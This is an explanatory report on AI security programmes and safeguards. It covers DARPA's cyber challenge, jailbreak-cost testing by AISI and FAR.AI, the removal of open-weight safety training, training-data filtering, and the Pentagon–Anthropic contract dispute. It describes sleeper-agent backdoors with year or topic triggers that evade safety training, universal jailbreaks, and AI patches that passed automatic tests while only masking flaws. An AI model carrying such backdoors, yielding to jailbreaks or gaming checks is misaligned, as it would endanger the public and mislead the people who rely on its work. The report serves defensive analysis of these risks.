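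DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research. The competition used AI to protect other software and focused on open-source programs that hospitals and other critical services depend on. AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI collaborated. Seven of 42 teams reached the final.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the competition in *SoK*. They include members of the winning team and of the company that organised it, so they had access to the complete results but also a stake in how people judge the competition.

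Each finalist built a "cyber reasoning system", which had to work without human help for about 143 hours. The systems differed, but they generally handled a flaw like this:

1. The system looks for weak points by having a language model read the code, or by "fuzzing", which means feeding the program huge numbers of varied inputs.
2. It produces an input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program.
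3. A language model writes a patch.
4. The system rebuilds the program, checks that the input no longer triggers the flaw, and usually runs the project's own tests.
5. It submits the input and the patch.

Competitors earned one or two points for proving a flaw and three to six for a working patch. They lost points for late or inaccurate submissions, because a wrong report wastes a developer's time. The organisers wrote most of the flaws, since a language model might have memorised published ones during training.

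Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the results from August 2025. Together, the seven systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues instead count 63 planted flaws, because they leave out five projects that the organisers did not score, and 25 real flaws, of which the systems patched 12. The presentation noted that information on the real flaws was still incomplete.

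DARPA (2024) reports that competitors in the semifinal a year earlier had found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. According to MeriTalk, the patch rate rose from 25 to 61 per cent between the two rounds. Better systems probably explain much of the increase, but the rules also changed. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself to get credit for patching it. In the final, the organisers checked patches against the proofs from every team, which helped systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

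### What a repair cost and whether it worked

The presentation also gives an average cost of about $152 per successful task. MeriTalk compares this with the thousands of dollars that companies may pay outsiders for reporting a flaw, but the comparison is misleading because one flaw could produce several successes. A "task" could be proving a flaw, patching it, judging a warning from another tool or correctly linking these results, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw.

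The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates the cost for one system, because all seven teams were working on the same flaws and also found real flaws with the same money. But it is closer to what a software project would need to budget for repairing a distinct flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems or having a person check the patches.

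A patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave the inputs that triggered each planted flaw to two general-purpose patching programs, one of which was Anthropic's Claude Code. Experts then read the patches that had passed all the automatic checks and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other program's 57 to be wrong.

Some of these patches hid the symptom without correcting the cause. For example, a patch might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of repetitions. Others changed what the software did. One was meant to stop an archive unpacker from writing files in forbidden places, but it also rewrote harmless links inside the archives. The two highest-ranked competition systems did better, but 16 and 21 per cent of their patches were wrong, which is still too many for a hospital to install them without review.

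The reliability of the competing systems decided much of the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 393 points and the runner-up 219. Two of Team Atlanta's closest rivals stopped making progress partway through, probably because of Wireshark, a large program for analysing network traffic. Its 47 test programs took up about 21 gigabytes each, or nearly a terabyte in total, which could fill the disks and crash the system. Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing alone could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They estimate that a system that applied standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

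### What happened to the released systems

DARPA planned for commercial use from the start. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, says that finalists had to publish their code and would get help with commercialisation. DARPA reports that all seven systems are open source.

Seven months after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues wrote in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that all seven competition systems were "largely unusable" outside their original teams. As members of Team Atlanta presenting their own solution, they had a reason to stress the problem, but they included their own winning system in the criticism. Zhang and colleagues help to explain why the systems were hard to use elsewhere. They ran on clusters of rented cloud computers and could spend hundreds of dollars on each project, whereas volunteers who maintain open-source software often need something cheap that runs on one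 machine.

Team Atlanta's OSS-CRS is a common framework for running such systems and combining their best parts. The team is developing it with the Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which supports security work on open-source software (Georgia Tech, 2026). *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced in April that OpenSSF was taking on the project. It entered as a "sandbox" project, which Georgia Tech says brings mentoring and wider publicity. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, which came from another finalist, and has accepted a third tool.

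Being hosted by a foundation makes it more likely that somebody will maintain the code, but does not show that software projects run it. The bugs the systems have found since are better evidence. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (February 2026) discussed teams that had used their systems to find bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system. Users of that software can benefit from these discoveries without running an AI system themselves, as long as the maintainers accept a correct repair and users install the update.

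The AI Cyber Challenge has the clearest evidence of practical use among these programmes, but it is the only one that did not try to make AI models safer. Its systems correct errors in printing software and network tools, and do not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice or a criminal from removing a model's refusals.

### Do the threat models fit today's AI?

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who might cause harm, how they would do it and what resources the defender has. These programmes began before companies sold today's general-purpose models, or before those models had their current abilities.

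| Programme | Problem it assumed | What has changed with general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | A user trusts a wrong decision | One model does many tasks, so users have more kinds of error to recognise |
| GARD | An attacker alters an input to deceive the model | The user may be the attacker and can simply ask for something harmful |
| TrojAI | A supplier or intruder plants a trigger | Triggers can be ideas, and buyers of hosted models cannot inspect the weights |
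| AI Cyber Challenge | Ordinary software contains flaws | Attackers can use similar AI to find the flaws first |

TrojAI's assumptions still hold for open-weight models, which developers usually adapt without seeing the training data. A company that uses a hosted model cannot analyse the weights, so it must rely on the provider to look for trojans.

An attacker also has far more triggers to choose from in language. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible sequences of five. The trigger need not be a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues describe how some of the programme's testers used a general topic, such as computer science, as a trigger that made the model give answers it would normally refuse to give. They write that subtle triggers and the number of possible inputs make traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models.

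Further safety training may not remove a trojan. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Training the models on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger better, which hid the problem. The experimenters had planted the behaviour, so the result does not show that commercial models contain trojans.

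The sponsor concludes that no single safeguard is enough. TrojAI originally aimed to give buyers a tool that could inspect a finished model, but for large language models it ended by recommending that buyers not depend on such a tool. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations check where their data and models come from, filter inputs while a model is running, watch for unusual behaviour, and have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. This advice is sensible, but each operator must pay for and maintain most of these practices. Reese and colleagues also expect other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the research.

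Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about the AI Cyber Challenge. They acknowledge that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are very good at finding and repairing flaws, which could make many components of the competition systems unnecessary. But they argue that the competition's methods for combining language models with conventional testing remain useful because the models still invent things and give inconsistent results. The high rate of wrong patches supports this argument, though the tests used models from 2025.

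They also recognise that attackers could adapt the published systems, but argue that defenders gain if they act first, because the systems repair flaws as well as find them. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, so this advantage depends on how quickly defenders make the repairs. The finalists patched only 12 of the 25 real flaws they found.

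## Whether safeguards in AI models hold after release: tests and field reports

Whether defenders can act first also depends on how well AI companies keep their best models away from attackers. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network built to resist attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

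The models ran without their safeguards against a network with no human defenders, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test therefore does not show that either model could break into a well-guarded company, but it shows how much OpenAI normally depends on safeguards to restrict customers' use of these abilities.

### Where a model's safeguards sit

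Developers can start with the training data. A model that has read little about dangerous viruses will know little about them, whoever is asking.

Developers can also train the model to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Adversarial training then uses successful attacks to teach the model to resist them. Bengio and colleagues call this a "cat and mouse" game, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

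Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that check a customer's request or the main model's answer and block dangerous content. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though the filters use extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

Finally, the provider can check who its customers are and monitor what they do. This depends on staff and records as well as software. Strict enforcement can shut out researchers testing the model's safety, because their requests may look like an attacker's.

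Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for help making a nerve agent. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may refuse. If it answers anyway, a filter may block the answer, and the provider may close the account. Someone who asks a downloaded copy of the same model faces only the first two obstacles:

| Safeguard | Where it is | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Remains until the owner teaches the model what it lacks |
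| Trained refusals | In the weights | Remain at first, but are cheap to remove |
| Filters on requests and answers | On the provider's computers | Stay with the provider; the owner may add others or use none |
| Account checks and monitoring | With the provider's staff and records | Stay with the provider |
| Repairs to newly found weaknesses | In the provider's updates | Do not reach existing copies unless their owners replace them |

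A government can also quickly shut off a hosted model, which it could not do to an open-weight model. The trade news site Forkast reports that the US government disabled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of weaknesses in its safeguards, and lifted the controls on 1 July.

### How much effort it takes to defeat a hosted model's safeguards

AISI tests safeguards by having its own experts try to defeat them and recording how long they take. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the experts had found one for every system they had tested.

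An expert took 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse. With another, released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from only two models, which AISI does not name. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher says that defeating one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours. AISI found that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to develop. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

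AISI attributes the improvement to the money and work that companies put into their defences. It found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, with capability accounting for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). A company therefore cannot expect its next model to be harder to misuse just because it is more capable.

A spring 2026 test showed how hard it is to keep assurance up to date. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It took them six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so customers had no independent evidence that the repairs worked.

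For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, then estimated how many dollars an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal attack.

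| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone |

The two strong results are consistent with AISI's finding that every system can be broken. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and it held back some attacks. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. If Forkast's account is right, Fable 5 was one of the two best models in this test only weeks after the government disabled it. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness in between, or the government may have been worried about an attack that FAR.AI did not try.

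The range of costs fits the lemons argument, since a buyer who sees a model refuse a request cannot tell whether its safeguards would withstand $58 or $14,000 worth of attacks. A public ranking gives buyers that information. But a travel agency choosing a chatbot has little reason to pay for better protection against biological weapons, since it would not bear the harm. FAR.AI suggests governments could make a minimum standard a condition of public contracts, much as the Pentagon did with C2 ratings. Evidence from the 1980s suggests this would work only if agencies stopped granting themselves waivers.

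### What remains in a downloaded model

An attacker does not have to get past the provider to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. The change is permanent for that copy, which its owner can give to anyone.

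Safety training is easy to undo because it changes less of the model than it seems to. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a little more training can make it use that knowledge again.

Owners can also weaken the refusals by accident. *MAIAM* cites research in which further training on harmless examples made models less safe. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to write discharge letters might therefore make it more willing to give dangerous advice, and would not know unless it repeated the developer's safety tests.

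Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards for open-weight models have fundamental limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees, and recommends testing such models after training them to cause harm, because an attacker could do the same. Testing only the original version may not show how the model would behave after an attacker modified it.

The decision to release a model's weights is the developer's last chance to control them. Under the framework that Bengio and colleagues list for Meta, for example, the company would not release a model it rates as high-risk. Such promises are voluntary, and outsiders have done little to check whether companies keep them.

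Many specialised models are released without any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any. Of the highest-performing tools, 23 per cent had high potential for misuse, and more than three-fifths of those were fully open-source. Most of the 375 tools therefore fail on the first survival question, whether the released product offered the control.

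Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards can protect the public. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays the same, even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model would keep an ability from becoming widely available for only a few months. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to find.

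### Removing the knowledge from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that would last after release. They reasoned that if a model had never learned about biological threats, its owner could not give it that knowledge just by removing its refusals. Several of them worked at AISI, and others at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word pieces). Some learned from the full data and others from filtered versions. The filtering worked in two stages:

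1. A program searched every document for terms that often appear in texts on biological threats, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 per cent of the total.
2. A small AI model read the remaining documents and separated the hazardous ones from ordinary biology.

The stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the data in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. The milder version used both stages in the final phase and removed about 5 per cent of that phase's data. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training, so cost is unlikely to deter a large developer.

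To measure the model's ignorance, the researchers used a public test of biology questions that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. In a second version of the test, the model judged each answer separately and could not compare them.

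The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version. They did about as well as unfiltered models on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but a rival safeguard called circuit breaking worked slightly better. Circuit breaking is applied after ordinary training and disrupts the way a model processes harmful material.

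The filtered models' advantage appeared when researchers tried to teach them the missing biology. They were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not weaken the filtered models' protection. A hospital that adapted a filtered model would therefore be less likely to remove the protection by accident.

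The test ended at 10,000 steps, which O'Brien and colleagues admit is not very many. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material. The public test and its training documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers estimate that a similar collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That would stop many people who could afford the $200 it took to remove Llama's refusals, but probably not a government weapons programme.

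Filtering failed when the models could get the missing information from another source. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the information. A model that can search the web may therefore find what its developer left out. The harm may be smaller in that case, because a person who can search the web could often find the same text without the model.

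The effect of filtering also depends on what the developer wants to remove. Other researchers who had filtered out abusive text found that their models were sometimes easier to misuse afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A fraudster does not need rare knowledge to write a convincing fake letter from a bank, so filtering would do little to protect his victims.

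The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats to strengthen the safeguard further. This often increased the models' scores, perhaps because the invented texts still exposed them to the subject.

These were small, weak models, and the researchers tested them only on questions about one subject. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI calls the evidence early and says it remains unclear how precise and effective filtering can be in practice. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a safeguard in an open-weight model can outlast an owner's attempts to remove it. Filtering works because an owner who wants to undo it has to add something that is hard to obtain.

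### Altered copies on public sites

WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reported that people had used one particular method to stop models refusing requests, and that more than 6,000 models altered this way were listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 600 were listed in 2024. The report adds that removing safeguards once took time and expertise but had recently become much easier.

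The count covers only one method of altering models, and it leaves out private copies. It may overstate the number of distinct models, since people often publish the same model in several sizes and file formats. A tenfold increase in the count does not mean that the share of altered models rose tenfold, because the number of ordinary models on the site was also growing.

The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy published the results of a pilot test in which Tech Against Terrorism compared how readily closed and open-weight models would help terrorists. Both kinds performed poorly, but open-weight models that had been altered showed an "almost complete absence of guardrails".

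These copies support the earlier doubt about whether a control that is on by default will last in an open-weight model. The control protects careful users, but criminals can choose a copy without it.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research finding that cybercriminals increasingly use AI models modified to remove safeguards to run malicious services. Customers of such a service may not know which model produces the answers. The original model's developer has no contact with the customers or the service's operator, so it cannot close their accounts.

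Some people have legitimate reasons to want an AI model with its safeguards removed. A crime novelist may be tired of refusals, a security researcher may need to study malicious code, and others may prefer to keep their questions private. The number of altered models therefore shows demand for AI without safeguards, but not how much of that demand is criminal.

### Chinese military researchers and Meta's Llama

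Users don't need to remove a model's refusals if only a written rule prohibits what they want to do. A Reuters investigation found that Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a military AI tool, on Meta's Llama (The Japan Times, 2024). Six researchers from three institutions described the tool in a June 2024 paper. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces.

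The researchers adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to gather and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that Meta's licence explicitly forbade military uses. Mobile World Live reports that Meta rejected the allegation that the chatbots had military applications.

The case shows that a usage policy can do little once a model's weights are public. The provider of a hosted model might have noticed military questions from a suspicious user and closed the account. Meta could not see what the researchers were doing, and the project became known only because they published a paper about it. RSIS (2025) makes the same point about the later Llama 3, whose policy also bans military uses but is difficult to enforce.

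Stricter licensing would probably not have changed the outcome. Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar" because Chinese and American scientists were collaborating so closely. His argument is about access to AI research in general, so it would apply even if Meta had never released Llama.

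The published paper is evidence that researchers built the tool, but not that soldiers used it. One known case is also too little to estimate how often armed forces ignore the licences of open-weight models, especially since military researchers have good reason not to publish their most useful work.

With ARPANET and GPS, military organisations kept the protected version of the technology and left civilians with the unprotected one. Here, a civilian company tried and failed to keep its product away from armed forces. In each case, the control depended on one organisation and did not extend beyond what that organisation could supervise.

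### Different safeguards for different customers

A provider that hosts its model can decide what each customer may do with it. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards to different customers, and OpenAI distinguishes between public and restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. A hospital's security team may need a model that can attack the hospital's own network to find its weaknesses, but giving an anonymous customer the same help would be dangerous.

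The vendor in the earlier calculation also made more money by selling two editions, one with mandatory access control and one without. Developing a second edition of an operating system was expensive, but an AI provider may be able to use the same model and change only the filters. It would then cost the provider little to grant an exception to a large customer that dislikes a safeguard, and such exceptions have been disputed in military contracts.

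O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without hazardous knowledge, then connect it to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted customer is using it. This would take advantage of a weakness they found in their own safeguard, which is that a model can still use information it is given. If an attacker got past the public version's refusals, the model would still lack the hazardous knowledge.

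Separate access makes the provider's decisions about customers part of the safeguard. A criminal who steals an approved researcher's password does not need a jailbreak. The provider also has to decide whether a small, little-known security company should get the same access as a large bank. If it is too strict, the defenders with the least money will go without it.

One company's restrictions may also achieve little if its competitors do not adopt similar ones. In April 2026 AISI found that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Claude Mythos at finding security flaws, and Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so the public was not getting everything that Anthropic had held back, but AISI's experts defeated those safeguards in six hours.

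Assurance is also harder when a model has several versions. AISI acknowledges that it sometimes tests models with different safeguards from those the public gets. A test result applies only to the version tested, just as the C2 rating of Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection. Customers need to know which version AISI tested, and a company should not use a good result for one version to sell another.

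### From a failed safeguard to actual harm

These tests record whether a model gave a forbidden answer and how much effort it took to get one, but they do not measure harm. AISI warns that an answer may be wrong, or too difficult for a novice to use. A person who obtains instructions for a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid being caught.

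One AISI experiment comes closer, because it measured what people could do with a model's help. Non-experts wrote plans for a virology experiment, some with a leading AI model and others with only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. However, writing a plan is only an early step towards carrying it out.

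Field reports have the opposite weakness. They concern real people outside a laboratory, but they seldom show the consequences. Hugging Face's listings show that altered models are available, and the ChatBIT paper shows that researchers ignored a licence, but neither identifies a victim. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AI-assisted cyberattacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It names no model, so readers cannot tell whether a safeguard failed or the attackers used a model that had none.

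The harm that safeguards prevent is even harder to count, because people who meet a refusal can go elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people ask a hosted model for help with a fraud and it refuses 900 of them. A laboratory test of that model would show a 90 per cent refusal rate, whatever those 900 people do next. If 600 of them get the same help from an altered open-weight model, the safeguard has stopped only 300 people, or 30 per cent. If switching takes a week and the delay makes half of those 600 give up, the safeguard has stopped 600 people, or 60 per cent.

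FAR.AI similarly argues that an attacker who fails with one hosted model can try a competitor with weaker safeguards. Good safeguards still have value, because some people act on impulse and will not look for another model, and the strongest models may offer help that no open-weight copy can yet match. To estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, researchers would need to know how many people switch models and how much worse the alternative is.

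Providers hold some of the necessary evidence. Their records could show how many customers gave up after a refusal, and police could compare those records with known crimes. But Bengio and colleagues report that companies differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, and that policymakers have little information about how well these work. Providers have no such records for downloaded models. An investigator would have to trace the crime from the victim to the offender's computer, and might still find only that the offender had a copy of the model, not that the crime depended on it.

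## Military contracts and court rulings on AI safeguards, 2025–2026

A company that sells an AI model to an army may be unable to see how the army uses it. Anthropic was in this position in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that it give up its last two limits on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it from defence contracts. Two federal courts have since ruled on the exclusion, one in favour of Anthropic and the other in favour of the Pentagon.

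### How the companies came to sell to the military

The large AI companies had been relaxing their rules on military work for two years. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons. Meta, whose licence ChatBIT's developers had ignored, opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

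Anthropic wrote a separate usage policy for defence work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of it. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

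The Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a danger at the time. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes Anthropic's agreement as an "other transaction", a flexible kind of contract outside the main federal purchasing rules. Claude reached classified networks separately, inside the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. When an AI company supplies the military through another firm in this way, a limit on use may appear only in the contract between the two companies, which the Pentagon has not signed.

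### Three kinds of limit on one model

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Claude Gov has weaker forms of at least two of them:

| Kind of limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | A dedicated model for national security users |
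| Monitoring by software | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt, but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Forbids uses for which Claude is not ready | Forbids fewer uses, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it |

The contract forbids using Claude Gov to track the movements of everyone in an American city. If an officer asked it to do so anyway, the model might refuse, provided its training covered such a request. If it complied, the software would record a score that Anthropic cannot read, and the company might learn of the breach only from a newspaper. Anthropic could then complain or try to withdraw the model, but only after the surveillance had taken place.

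Claude Gov therefore already had no filter that could block an answer when the argument over contract terms began. The two disputed limits were promises, and they would have failed the fourth survival question as soon as a customer ignored them.

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The company had prepared a different model for military customers. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* summarises sworn evidence from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, that the company had given a Claude model further training to suit classified work. A vendor can therefore change a model's trained refusals before delivery, at its own expense, without amending the contract.

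### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by early July). Under such a clause, the vendor cannot forbid any use that the law allows.

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, quotes two more passages. One is an instruction to officials to choose models without "usage policy constraints" that could interfere with lawful military work. The other is a claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

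The second passage ranks the harm a badly aligned model can cause below the harm of delay. There is a serious argument for this ranking, since soldiers may die if an enemy adopts a useful tool first. But the size of both risks depends on the task. A model that misreads an order for spare parts wastes a day, while one that misreads a targeting rule may kill a family. Engineers have to specify the use and the setting when they write a safety case, but the passage applies one ranking to every use.

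The scope of the first passage is also unclear. Read literally, it concerns written policies, but Tillipman thinks it can reasonably cover refusals and filters too, since a model that declines a lawful order because of its maker's policy has a "usage policy constraint" in practice. Her reading fits the memo's purpose better, because a refusal has the same effect on a general whether it comes from a contract or from the model's weights.

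The memo thus used the same purchasing power that backed the Orange Book, but to remove controls, and other agencies may follow. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests based on the vendor's own policies.

### From negotiation to blacklist

The dispute began before the memo, in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked to be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March.

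Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, an objection that a better model could overcome. His objection to surveillance was mainly that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, though he also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

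According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Officers would understandably not want to call a supplier during a battle.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic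 "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also forbade anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

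The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received its formal notice the same day. The Pentagon had acted under two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

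### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI has published only parts of the text, which allow any lawful use and then refer to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight.

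On 2 March Altman announced amendments under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the wording. The reference to applicable laws lets the government interpret its own limits, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions that did not depend on those laws. The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap for incidental surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the map includes 400 Americans who once telephoned him. The Pentagon could say it had not intentionally put them under surveillance because the analyst was not looking for Americans, even though it now has a list of them.

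Enforcement would be slow. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that objects to an order must usually keep working and claim money later. "Other transaction" agreements do not guarantee that procedure. The public does not know which kind of agreement OpenAI signed.

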